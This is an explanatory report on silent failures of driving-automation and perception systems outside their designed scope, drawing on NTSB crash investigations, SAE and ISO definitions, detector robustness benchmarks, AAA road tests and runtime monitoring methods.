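# Silent failures of automated systems outside their designed scope, and why operators miss them

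## What a designed scope is and what makes a failure silent

Automated systems steer cars, fly aircraft, hold ships on course, run chemical plants and mark suspicious areas on medical scans. Engineers build each system for a certain range of conditions, called its designed scope. Outside that scope, a system may act wrongly or fail to act, and the failure is silent if the system gives no alert. The operator, who is responsible for supervising the system and stepping in, must then notice and correct the failure. The operator may be a driver, a pilot, a ship's watch officer or a radiologist.

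On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot system steering and controlling speed. An exit lane split off to the left, and a paved triangle between the two lanes ended in a concrete barrier. The painted line on the car's side of the triangle had faded and was less clear than the line on the far side. Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left and took the car into the triangle. It gave no alert. Six seconds later, the car hit the cushion in front of the barrier at 71 mph, and the driver died.

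This account comes from *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its investigators blamed limitations of the vision software but could not establish exactly why the steering moved. Tesla's engineers suspected that the software briefly lost its estimate of the lane, picked up the stronger line on the far side of the triangle, or both.

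### The limits of a designed scope

In driving automation, a designed scope is formally called an operational design domain. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, published by the engineering association SAE International (2021), defines it as the operating conditions a system is specifically designed for. These can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular road and traffic features. One SAE example is a feature meant only for controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Another is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

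The designed scope of a product on sale is messier. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. After two fatal crashes in 2024, the NTSB set out the system's conditions of use in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The table lists some of its limits in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in those crashes.

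| Condition | Limit | How the driver meets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Hands-free mode works only on certain mapped, limited-access highways | Software blocks the mode elsewhere |
| Lane markings | Both sides of the lane need visible markings | Software blocks or ends the mode |
| Speed | Hands-free mode works up to 80 mph | Software switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel |
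| Light | Collision warning and automatic braking have limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night | Warning in the owner's manual |
| Stationary vehicles | Above 65 mph, cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving | The manual does not specifically mention it |

Software can enforce a limit even if the driver doesn't know about it, but a limit in the manual works only if the driver reads it, remembers it and judges the road correctly. Tesla relied heavily on the manual, which contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's features. It also used an on-screen notice to tell drivers not to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, on highways where lane markings were "absent, faded, or ambiguous". Yet the software let drivers switch on Autopilot wherever it could detect lane markings.

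Highway 101 was a divided road with no cross-traffic, so it met the main conditions in Tesla's notice except where the line was faded. The fading ran along roughly half of a 630-foot triangle, a distance a car at 65 mph covers in a little over three seconds. A driver would be unlikely to switch the system off for such a short stretch.

Ford set the Mach-E's 65 mph limit deliberately. It told the NTSB that at long range the car's sensors are more likely to mistake signs, overpasses and bridge abutments for stopped vehicles, and that braking suddenly for no reason would affect surrounding traffic. Ford therefore knew about the limit, but even a careful reader of the manual might not. Other limits have never been written down because no engineer thought to test a particular combination of paint, light and road layout.

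### Who has to notice

SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and three of them matter here.

- **Level 2, partial automation.** The system steers and controls speed. The driver must watch the road, respond to whatever the system misses, and decide whether conditions suit it in the first place. Autopilot and BlueCruise are both Level 2 systems.
- **Level 3.** The system does all of the driving within its scope and has to detect when it is about to leave that scope. It then issues a takeover request, an alert telling the operator to resume control, and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The operator need not supervise, but must respond to the request, or to something as obvious as a burst tyre. SAE compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having watched it.
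- **Level 4.** The system also handles its own fallback, bringing the car to a safe stop if necessary. The person inside is a passenger.

A Level 3 feature would have had to handle the faded line at Mountain View differently. SAE describes a Level 3 highway feature that needs visible lane lines. If the lines disappear for a short stretch, it continues by using a digital map or following the car ahead. If they disappear for longer, it issues a takeover request. SAE requires features at Levels 3 and 4 to monitor and enforce their own scope, but does not require this at Level 2. Under safety guidance from the University of York, a vehicle driving autonomously should likewise detect when its defined conditions no longer hold. The international standard for specifying a designed scope, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, also applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4. The rules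 about scope are therefore loosest for Level 2, which depends most on the driver's knowledge of the limits.

The SAE levels describe who is supposed to notice when a system leaves its scope. SAE states explicitly that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. By the same reasoning, a system that fails to monitor its scope still has the role of monitoring it. If a Level 3 system leaves its scope without detecting this, it issues no takeover request, and the person in the seat has no duty to be watching.

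### Broken, inadequate or misunderstood

Sometimes a component breaks. In one SAE example, a camera fault prevents a steering feature from reliably detecting lane markings, so the feature displays a malfunction message and switches itself off. Car makers deal with hazards from faulty electrical and electronic parts under the ISO 26262 standard.

Every component can work as its makers intended and still be inadequate for the situation. ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such cases and calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It may be an insufficiency of specification, meaning that engineers left something out of their description of what the vehicle or one of its parts should do, or a performance insufficiency, meaning that the description is sound but a sensor or algorithm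 falls short of it. Either can have no effect until a specific feature of a scene, called a triggering condition, exposes it.

The Mountain View crash looks like a performance insufficiency, because the car was supposed to stay in its lane and the vision software did not find the lane. Ford's rule about stationary vehicles is harder to classify because engineers specified it deliberately, to compensate for the sensors' poor performance at long range.

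ISO adds that these weaknesses are especially relevant to machine learning. Learned perception software is trained on examples to find lanes, vehicles, people and other objects in sensor data, and nobody writes out the rules it uses. It can therefore give a wrong answer when an input is unlike its training examples (an out-of-distribution input), even when every part is working. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision.

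In other cases the automation works correctly, but the operator is wrong about what it is doing. ISO's example of this mode confusion is a driver who thinks a function is on when it is off. A Mach-E driver could easily become confused about the car's hands-free and hands-required modes. They have separate icons on the instrument panel, and the car switches from one to the other by itself when the driver accelerates past 80 mph.

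SAE's definition of "system failure" excludes temporary lapses by a Level 2 system that result from its inherent design limitations. By that definition, Autopilot had no system failure at Mountain View. Research on silent failures uses "failure" more broadly, for any wrong or missing action by the automation, and so does the rest of this report.

### Announced and silent failures

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, call a failure silent when the automation gives the driver no explicit alert. A system can alert the driver only to failures it detects. Autosteer, for example, displays a message that it is temporarily unavailable when the camera or sensors do not supply adequate data. If the data are adequate but the software misreads them, there may be nothing to trigger the message. This is why functional insufficiencies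 often produce no alert, while broken parts often do.

Designers can add a runtime monitor, a component that watches the automation during use and tries to detect when its output is unreliable. In June 2018, Tesla added a partial version, which immediately alerted drivers with their hands off the wheel if the software detected unusual lane lines, or found no valid lane and no car ahead. The NTSB could not say whether this would have prevented the crash.

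The boundary between silent and signalled failures is less sharp than the definition suggests. Mole and colleagues point out that an alert consisting only of an icon is in effect silent for a driver who is looking elsewhere. Other alerts are unrelated to the fault. Earlier on the Mountain View trip, Autopilot had twice shown the driver a visual prompt to hold the wheel and once sounded a warning, but these alerts concerned his hands and gave no information about the lane.

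The evidence available to the operator also depends on whether the automation has missed a hazard or taken a wrong action. When it misses a hazard, the car carries on as before, and the only evidence is on the road. A Mach-E closing on a stopped car at 70 mph can feel like ordinary cruising until very late. A wrong action produces movement the operator can notice, such as the steering wheel turning or the car drifting towards a line. Both kinds of failure happened at Mountain View, one after the other. Once the car was in the triangle, the cruise control no longer detected the vehicle it had been following and accelerated from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. The collision warning and automatic braking, which Tesla had designed to detect vehicles, then did not respond to the cushion.

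In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) divide silent failures into those where the software's perception misses the hazard, those where its planned path conflicts with the hazard, and those where both happen. They also separate visible hazards from hidden ones, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked car, where the car is the driver's only clue. They think silent failures are probably more common at Level 2 than failures with a takeover request, but they give no count.

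### From fault to rescue

An operator can rescue a failing system only if every one of several steps succeeds. The fault has to produce a cue that a person could see, hear or feel. The operator has to be paying attention, recognise the cue as a sign of a fault rather than normal behaviour, decide what to do, and act while there is still time.

For a car drifting out of its lane, the usual measure of the time available is time-to-lane-crossing (TLC), the seconds left before the car crosses the lane edge if nobody corrects it. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, the margin that remains when the driver takes over is a subtraction:

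TLC at takeover = TLC at the moment of failure − reaction time

Suppose a fault would carry the car over the edge in 4.7 seconds. A driver who takes over after 1.5 seconds has 3.2 seconds left to steer back. If a more severe fault took only 1.2 seconds, the same driver would react too late. Reaction time alone is therefore a poor measure of safety.

The Mountain View driver had completed this chain before. His car's logs include two earlier morning trips, on 27 February and 19 March, when Autosteer steered left at what appears to be the same spot. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. After the March incident he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning", so he knew about the fault and where it happened.

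On the day of the crash there was only minor glare, the lane lines were visible to a human eye, and nothing blocked the driver's view of the barrier. He neither braked nor steered. A game was open in the foreground on his phone. The data do not show whether he was holding the phone, but the NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him. If so, he missed the failure because he was not watching the road, even though he already knew about the fault.

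Researchers have names for several ways in which human oversight fails. Complacency is monitoring automation less often than its actual reliability warrants, so that faults go unnoticed. Long periods of consistent, reliable behaviour by the automation encourage it. Automation bias is following an automated aid's output, or its silence, instead of checking the evidence oneself, as when a radiologist passes over an area because the software did not mark it. Vigilance decrement is people's tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, and it occurs even when no automation is involved. Formal theories of monitoring try to explain the failures that these terms describe.

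The usual technical answer is a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to estimate whether a driver is paying attention and triggers alerts. Its effectiveness depends largely on what it measures and how long it waits before alerting the driver. Autopilot in 2018 measured the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which reveals little about where the driver is looking. When following another car on a divided highway, it allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel before the first visual prompt. The failure at Mountain View lasted six seconds. BlueCruise monitors the driver's eyes and head with a camera and gives its first alert after five seconds of looking away from the road, a delay that would still have used up most of the time available at Mountain View.

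Different kinds of study can reach different conclusions about silent failures without any of them being wrong, because each observes different stages of a failure. A bench test of lane detection counts errors with no driver to correct them. In a simulator, the experimenter creates the fault and times the response, usually with participants who know they are being watched. On real roads, faults are rarer and drivers choose when to use the system. Crash files mostly record cases in which the driver did not correct the fault in time. Investigators found the two successful corrections at Mountain View because a death led them to review 15 days of one car's logs, and they acknowledged that there may have been others.

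## How lane and object detection fail: bench tests and track tests

In a bench test, researchers run perception software on recorded images and compare its output with hand-marked lane lines and object boxes. They count every error, including many that a driver would correct almost without noticing. In track and road tests, they run the software in a car and judge it by how the car moves.

### From camera image to steering and braking

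Most lane-centring systems find the lane lines, choose a path between them and steer along it. Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, ran several lane detectors through the steering software of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. Their set-up worked like this:

1. A forward-facing camera delivers 20 images a second.
2. A neural network finds the lane lines in each image.
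3. Software projects the lines onto a view of the road from above, because steering needs distances in metres rather than pixels.
4. The midpoint between the left and right lines becomes the path.
5. A controller works out the steering angle that follows this path at the current speed. A cap on how far the angle can change at each step keeps the car stable.

Some lane-detection networks label every pixel as line or not line, and later software joins the pixels into curves. Others pick one point per line in each row of the image. A third type starts from straight candidate lines and predicts how far the paint lies to either side of them. A fourth predicts the coefficients of a curve directly. It needs so little computing that it runs on a smartphone-like device, but it tends to predict straight lines because most lines in the training data are straight.

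Under the midpoint rule, a perception error moves the car. If the network identifies a line two metres too far left as the left edge of the lane, the midpoint shifts one metre left and the controller steers there accurately. The software still detects two clear lines, so there is no obvious trigger for an alert. Tesla's engineers suspected that something like this happened in the Mountain View crash.

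An object detector draws many candidate boxes around possible objects in each image and scores each box for every category in its training data, such as car or person. Two-stage detectors like Faster R-CNN first pick out promising regions and then classify them, while one-stage detectors like the YOLO family do both in a single pass. Software then merges duplicate boxes and discards any that score below a confidence threshold. Later software tracks the remaining boxes from image to image, estimates the objects' distance and speed, and triggers the brakes if necessary. If a stopped lorry's box scores just below the threshold, this later software receives no information about the lorry.

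### Missed objects and false braking

A low threshold lets through more real obstacles, but also more phantoms, such as shadows and overhead signs. As an invented example, suppose a fleet of cars meets 100 stopped vehicles in its path and 100,000 harmless things that look slightly like one.

| Threshold | Stopped vehicles missed | Harmless things that trigger braking | Share of all braking that is false |
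|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 500 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 50 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 2 | 3% |

At 0.3, the detector wrongly brakes for only 0.5% of harmless things, but there are so many of them that these false stops still make up most of its braking. On a busy motorway, each false stop risks a rear-end crash. This pushes designers towards accepting more misses, which are silent errors. Ford's 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles is an extreme version of the same choice.

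Now suppose snow lowers the score of every stopped vehicle by 0.3 while the threshold stays at 0.6. The detector will miss every vehicle that would have scored below 0.9 in clear weather, so it will miss 30 vehicles instead of 10. No component has failed, and the driver gets no sign of the change.

The usual way of choosing a threshold does not protect against this. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar objects, engineers usually pick the threshold that scores best on test images of the same kind as the training images.

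### Why a network can be confident and wrong

It is tempting to read a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the answer is right. For familiar images this can be roughly true. For out-of-distribution inputs there is no such guarantee, because of the way networks compute confidence. A typical classifier gives each category k a raw score f_k and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

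confidence in k = exp(f_k) / sum of exp(f_j) over all categories j

Confidence depends only on the gaps between raw scores. So an input can get high confidence for "car" because its scores for "person" and "bus" are much lower, even if it looks little like any car in the training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved an extreme version of this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero, so it divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every raw score is affine, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

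Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. This traces a ray outward from the origin. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the ray cannot keep crossing into new ones, and beyond some point it stays in a single region for good. From there on, the raw score of category k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The gap between the leading category and any other then grows in proportion to α. For example, take two categories with equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.2. At α = 10 the gap is 2, and the leader gets a confidence of 88%. At α = 50 the gap is 10, and it gets 99.995%. The confidence tends to 1 as the input moves ever further from anything in the training data. The proof needs only a mild condition, that no two categories have identical weights in a region, and it then holds for almost every direction.

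Some obvious repairs do not solve the problem. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant slows the growth of the gap but does not stop it. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not work either, because the answers at issue have high confidence. Not all classifiers have this flaw. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored training examples, spread their confidence evenly over the categories when the input is far from all of those examples.

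Pixel values have a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled up forever, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Snow changes the pattern of an image rather than scaling up its pixel values. Many current detectors also use attention layers or functions smoother than ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. The proof therefore does not show that a snowy road will produce a confident error, but it does show that a standard network does not automatically become less confident as its inputs become stranger. Training can change this to some extent. When Hein and colleagues penalised confident answers on images of random noise, confidence fell on both noise and unrelated photographs, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

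### Bad weather and darkness

At a given threshold, a detector's precision is the share of its boxes that are right, and its recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A box usually counts as right if it has the correct category and its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Benchmarks often report average precision, which summarises precision and recall across the range of thresholds.

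*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) reports the standard early experiment. The team digitally degraded test images from three well-known collections in 15 ways, including snow, fog, blur and sensor noise, each at five strengths. The detectors had trained only on clean images. Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score on one collection of fairly simple photographs, but only 33% on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects. In some failures, a person could still see the object clearly.

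These percentages give equal weight to all 75 kinds of damage, so they do not describe any real climate. Digital snow also only approximates real snow. Later benchmarks, such as the one in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), use depth information to make the damage more realistic.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on about 12,000 clear daytime images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. Average precision fell by 0–3% in fog, 16–24% in snow, 19–35% in rain and 50–63% at night. Ordinary darkness did far more damage than snow, but this order also depends on which conditions the training images left out. A car maker would normally include night scenes, so these figures measure the effect of operating outside the training conditions more than the quality of products on sale.

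The figures for individual categories show two quite different ways of getting worse.

| Detector and object | Precision, clear day | Precision, night | Recall, clear day | Recall, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m, people | 75% | 74% | 55% | 36% |
| YOLO11m, cars | 85% | 69% | 76% | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN, people | 35% | 31% | 59% | 39% |
| Faster R-CNN, cars | 48% | 18% | 81% | 69% |

YOLO11m drew far fewer boxes around people at night than by day, but the boxes it did draw were about as reliable, so anyone who checked only the boxes on the screen would have thought the detector was working normally. Faster R-CNN found more of the cars at night, but fewer than one in five of its car boxes were right, which would make it very hard to use for braking.

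Mahin and colleagues also measured calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. They grouped boxes by confidence, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that were correct, and averaged the gaps. For the YOLO detectors, the average gap stayed below 0.03 in all conditions, including at night. The calculation includes only boxes that the detector produced, so a well-calibrated detector can still miss most of the people in the road.

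The exact numbers are uncertain. The clear and bad-weather images come from separate datasets, so different cameras and streets may account for part of each drop. The night set contains only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the losses for those categories (73–91%) are imprecise. Still, every detector showed a drop of half or more at night, which is too large for the small sample of buses to explain.

More varied training helps, but not always against new kinds of image damage. Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one kind of damage did not improve recognition under other kinds. They repainted training images in the textures of random paintings, which made detectors more robust to all the kinds of damage tested, presumably by making texture a less reliable clue than shape. Another approach uses large general-purpose vision models, which work better in rain and snow but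 are slower than standard detectors. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) avoids the slowdown by having the large model label bad-weather footage in advance, then training a fast detector on the labels.

### Objects missing from the training data

Weather changes how known objects look, but a detector may have no category at all for something like a mattress that has fallen off a van. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) lists road debris, fallen cargo and temporary construction materials among the obstacles missing from training labels.

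A detector may put a box with the wrong label around an object outside its trained categories, or it may treat the object as background and report nothing. In driving, the wrong label is often the lesser problem, because a car that detects a mattress as a "car" can still brake for it. However, training encourages detectors to ignore everything outside their categories.

Researchers study this with open-set tests, in which some of the objects belong to categories that were absent from training. In a typical design, which *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) uses, a detector trains on 20 categories and then faces images that also contain objects from 60 others. One common measure, absolute open-set error, counts the unknown objects that the detector labels as known ones. Another, called wilderness impact, measures how much the unknown objects reduce precision:

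wilderness impact = (precision on known objects alone / precision with unknown objects added) − 1

If precision falls from 80% to 64% when the unknown objects appear, the wilderness impact is 0.25.

Both of these measures reward a detector for ignoring a mattress, because an object without a box counts as neither mislabelled nor a false box. A third measure, average precision on the unknown objects, does penalise this, but it depends on complete labels because an object that nobody labelled cannot count as a miss. *Beyond Known Objects* therefore introduces a test set with extra hand-made labels for both known and unknown objects. The 60 added categories in the older design come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that includes many animals and household goods. Good results there would be encouraging but would not show that a detector can find a strip of tyre on a motorway.

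### Lane-detection scores and staying in lane

Lane detectors have their own scoring system, from a 2017 competition run by the trucking company TuSimple. It defines accuracy as the share of points along a line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the hand-marked line. A whole line counts as found if about 85% or more of its points are right. A second measure, the F1 score, combines the precision and recall of whole lines.

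Neither measure reflects how much an error affects steering. A point just ahead of the bumper counts the same as one near the horizon, although the near one matters more. The lines of the car's own lane also count the same as those of the next lane. If a detector misses the far edge of the neighbouring lane, the steering is unaffected. If it misses the line between the two lanes instead, its accuracy is the same, but the steering software may mistake the neighbouring lane's far edge for the boundary of the car's own lane and move the car into the neighbouring lane.

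Sato and Chen tested how much this matters by letting four detectors steer a simulated car through 100 one-second clips of real driving, all at more than 30 mph. As the car drifted, software redrew the camera view to match its new position. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 78% to 93%, but their largest deviations from the lane centre averaged between 18 and 21 cm. The figure was 20 cm for the least accurate detector and 21 cm for the most accurate. After more training on the same kind of footage, all four detectors were 92–93% accurate, but their deviations varied more than before, from 13 to 20 cm.

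I would not conclude much from a few centimetres over one second of ordinary road, where none of the detectors came close to steering the car out of its lane. Sato and Chen argue that pursuing higher accuracy may have made driving worse, because accuracy and deviation have a strong negative correlation across clips. But deviation measures error, so a negative correlation would normally mean that better detection goes with better lane keeping. The comparison between detectors supports the narrower claim that a difference of 15 percentage points in accuracy can make no practical difference to steering, and that two detectors with equal accuracy can steer differently.

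There are fewer tests of lane detection in bad conditions than of object detection. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) calls such tests scarce and introduces a benchmark for them. Weather may not be the main difficulty. *LanePerf* (2025), which studied ways to estimate a lane detector's accuracy without hand-made labels, found that the estimates were worst when the road layout changed and best when only the weather changed. This evidence is indirect, but it fits Mountain View, where paint and layout caused the trouble in good visibility.

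### End-to-end driving models

Newer systems often replace the separate steps with an end-to-end model, which takes in camera images and outputs a path for the car. The model may not produce lane lines or boxes along the way, and a tester can then count only bad paths, not missed pedestrians. Many recent end-to-end models build on vision-language models, which have learned from large amounts of text and images and might therefore cope better with unusual scenes.

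*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a common test set-up for ten families of these models. It tests six of them and one end-to-end model of another type on about 12,000 recorded scenes. Each model planned the next four seconds of driving and was scored out of 100. On clean images, the best earlier models scored about 91. Most lost only a few points when the researchers blurred or darkened the images. The detectors in the tests above lost far more, but the scores are not comparable and the image damage here was moderate.

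A high score on clean images did not guarantee robustness. AutoVLA, one of the stronger models on clean images, fell from 89.5 to 80.4 when the researchers halved the brightness. NoRD, which started almost four points lower, fell only to 84.1 and overtook it. In simulated snow, 17 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. Fu and colleagues cut the average drop on blurred and darkened images from 2.2 points to 0.4 by adding such images to the training data, without lowering scores on clean images. The benefit carried over to motion blur but hardly at all to other kinds of damage, much as the older work on recognition would suggest.

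These scenes are recordings, so the traffic cannot respond to the model's plan and a small error has no time to grow. Closed-loop tests let the model drive in a simulator. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each ordinary route with one at the same location that contains something unfamiliar in the scenery, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users. Comparing results on the two routes isolates the effect of the unfamiliar element. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports that a model called AutoMoT scored 97.6 out of 100 on reserved test routes from Bench2Drive, the dominant benchmark of this kind, and 79.5 on those from Fail2Drive. AutoMoT successfully completed 64% of all Fail2Drive routes. Adding a software layer that selects driving tasks according to current conditions raised this to 89%. However, the layer's developers had extended it for Fail2Drive's unusual conditions, so the gain is better evidence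 about known gaps than about undiscovered ones.

The scores themselves can mislead. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score for eight models mostly measured how long the car stood still, with a correlation of 0.97. Fu and colleagues found scenes where two plans that stayed within a metre of each other had scores that differed by 50 points or more. Such a gap is sometimes fair, since a metre can separate a near miss from a collision, but it makes small differences in average score hard to interpret.

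### Production cars on roads and tracks

Car makers rarely publish their perception software's errors, so outsiders must infer them from how the cars behave. *OpenLKA* (Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues, 2025), the largest open collection of lane-keeping data, contains 389 hours of driving from 62 production models, with video and signals from the cars' internal networks. Most of it comes from three drivers around Tampa, Florida, who used lane keeping as much as they safely could and sought out heavy rain, worn markings and sharp curves. Poor visibility of the lane lines, whatever the reason, accounted for more than 60% of the recorded cases in which the system disengaged.

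In clear conditions on fairly straight roads, the cars stayed within 20 cm of the lane centre. The failures were of several kinds, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, show from the same data:

- On pale concrete with white lines, a car drifted 40 cm to the right and then 80 cm to the left, almost out of its lane, with a large truck passing on that side. The driver took over.
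- At a merge, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 detected the lines clearly but drifted 40 cm as the right-hand line moved away, and then disengaged. A Ford Mach-E stayed centred where its lane split, possibly because its software follows whichever line continues unchanged.
- On a sharp left-hand bend, an Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide. The researchers suspect that limits on steering force or speed, which exist for safety, stopped the car from turning quickly enough.

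Only the first case is clearly a failure of perception. A driver would feel much the same drift in all three cases, but better lane detection would not have helped on the bend.

Faded markings, low contrast between paint and road, and sharp curves were the most common factors in the failures, and combinations of them produced drifts of 80 cm or more. The collection doesn't show how often an ordinary driver would meet such a failure, because the Tampa drivers looked for difficult roads. The drift measurements are also uncertain, because the researchers took each car's position in its lane from OpenPilot's own vision model, which also relies on learned perception and is probably least reliable where the paint is worst.

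In track tests by the American Automobile Association (AAA) in 2020, cars with partial automation hit a simulated disabled vehicle 66% of the time, at an average of 25 mph, Augusta Free Press reported. On public roads in the same study, 73% of errors involved leaving the lane or wandering within it. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company with an interest in showing the shortcomings of driver assistance, pointed out that all the owners' manuals warned that the systems might not react to a disabled vehicle partly outside the lane. The crashes therefore happened outside the documented scope, but AAA thought a driver could reasonably expect the car to stop in that situation.

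Newer cars still need a lot of help from the driver in heavy traffic. For AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), testers drove five recent models for 1,708 miles on congested Los Angeles highways. The makers designed all five systems for such traffic, so the test was within the designed scope. Drivers marked every event in which they thought the system behaved abnormally or unsafely.

| Event | Count | Driver intervened |
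|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a vehicle cutting in | 199 | 179 |
| Poor lane centring | 151 | 110 |
| Car did not move off again after a stop | 71 | 71 |
| Lane centring or cruise control switched off | 57 | 55 |
| Too little braking | 43 | 30 |
| Other | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 533 | 451 |

That is one event every 3.2 miles, or about every nine minutes. Not all were dangerous. A car that fails to move off after a stop is a nuisance, and its driver will soon notice. The poor lane centring ranged from driving slightly off-centre to steering out of the lane towards other vehicles. The results also depended heavily on the testers' judgement, although AAA rotated six testers through the cars to even this out.

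Some of the failures came with an alert, but drivers could miss it. When a system switched itself off, its icons and sounds could go unnoticed, particularly when the driver was looking at the road. A driver who watches the road, as the manual asks, may therefore go on believing that the car is steering.

The three models that required hands on the wheel had an event every 2.3 miles, while the two hands-free models, which work only on mapped highways, had one every 7.2 miles. AAA did not count the 126 times the hands-free models prompted the driver to take hold of the wheel again, often near worn markings or on fast curves. With these prompts included, the hands-free models needed the driver's attention every 3.1 miles, which removes most of the gap. The prompts are better than the other events because they alert the driver. With only five cars from five makers, it is hard to know whether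 the maps, the sensors or the brands made the difference.

### From test scores to risk on the road

YOLO11m missed 64% of the people in night-time images, but we can't infer from this how often a car using it would fail to react to a pedestrian. A camera that takes 20 images a second gives the detector 20 chances each second to find the same person. If each miss were independent of the last, the chance of missing that person in all 20 images would be less than one in 7,000. But the misses are not independent, because a dark coat against a dark hedge is just as hard to detect a twentieth of a second later. The true chance could be almost anywhere between that figure and 64%, and a benchmark of separate images cannot narrow it down. Many of the missed people may also be far away or on the pavement, where a miss has no immediate consequence.

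Tests with real vehicles avoid this problem but have too few trials. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports driving a car with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, sun glare and wet roads, with three runs per condition on one route. Even a system that fails on 63% of runs has a 5% chance of completing three without a fault. Fatal crashes are rarer still. The United States had 1.10 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to official figures in Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), while AAA's five cars covered 1,708 miles.

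A poor score does not necessarily mean a dangerous car, either. Studies that Wang and colleagues cite found 11–21% fewer crashes of the relevant type among cars with lane-departure warning, which relies on the same fallible detection of lines. A warning system can help even if it catches only some of the driver's mistakes. When the car steers, the risk depends on how many of the system's mistakes the driver catches. AAA's testers caught 451 in five days, but they were looking for them, and an ordinary driver might catch fewer.

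## Can a system detect its own perception failures?

In the AAA tests, drivers had to catch most of the cars' mistakes themselves. A runtime monitor could help the car detect some of these mistakes. It continuously computes a warning score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A Level 2 car could then alert the driver, and a Level 3 car could issue a takeover request. The driver would be warned of failures that would otherwise be silent, but the warning only helps if it comes in time and frequent false alarms haven't led the driver to ignore it.

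### How a monitor computes its warning

The cheapest monitors reuse the network's own output. One treats a low softmax confidence as a warning. Another, the energy score, also uses the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

energy = −log(sum of exp(f_k) over all categories k)

High energy is a warning, even when confidence is also high. Suppose one image gets raw scores of 10, 2 and 1, and another gets 3, −5 and −6. Both get a confidence of 99.95% because the gaps between their scores are the same, but their energies are −10 and −3, so the second image is more suspicious. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested both confidence and energy scores in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, along with distance scores, which measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. In object detection, confidence scores can't flag an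 object that the detector misses, because an object without a box has no confidence score.

An ensemble is several copies of a network that start training from different random settings. High variance among their answers is the warning sign. Steering angles of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees vary very little, but a spread of −5, 2 and 9 degrees indicates that something is wrong. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that takes less computation, runs a single network several times with random units switched off. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared the two methods.

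Reconstruction monitors examine the image, not the driving network. They use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The autoencoder learns to rebuild images similar to its training data well, so a large average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels suggests an unfamiliar scene.

Other monitors check for contradictions. If lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detects an obstacle where the camera shows open road, at least one of them is wrong. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, caution that extra sensors fitted only for monitoring are not always worth their cost. Checking for consistency over time needs no extra sensors. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, include a monitor that does this by scoring how much the car's recent plans and controls have changed.

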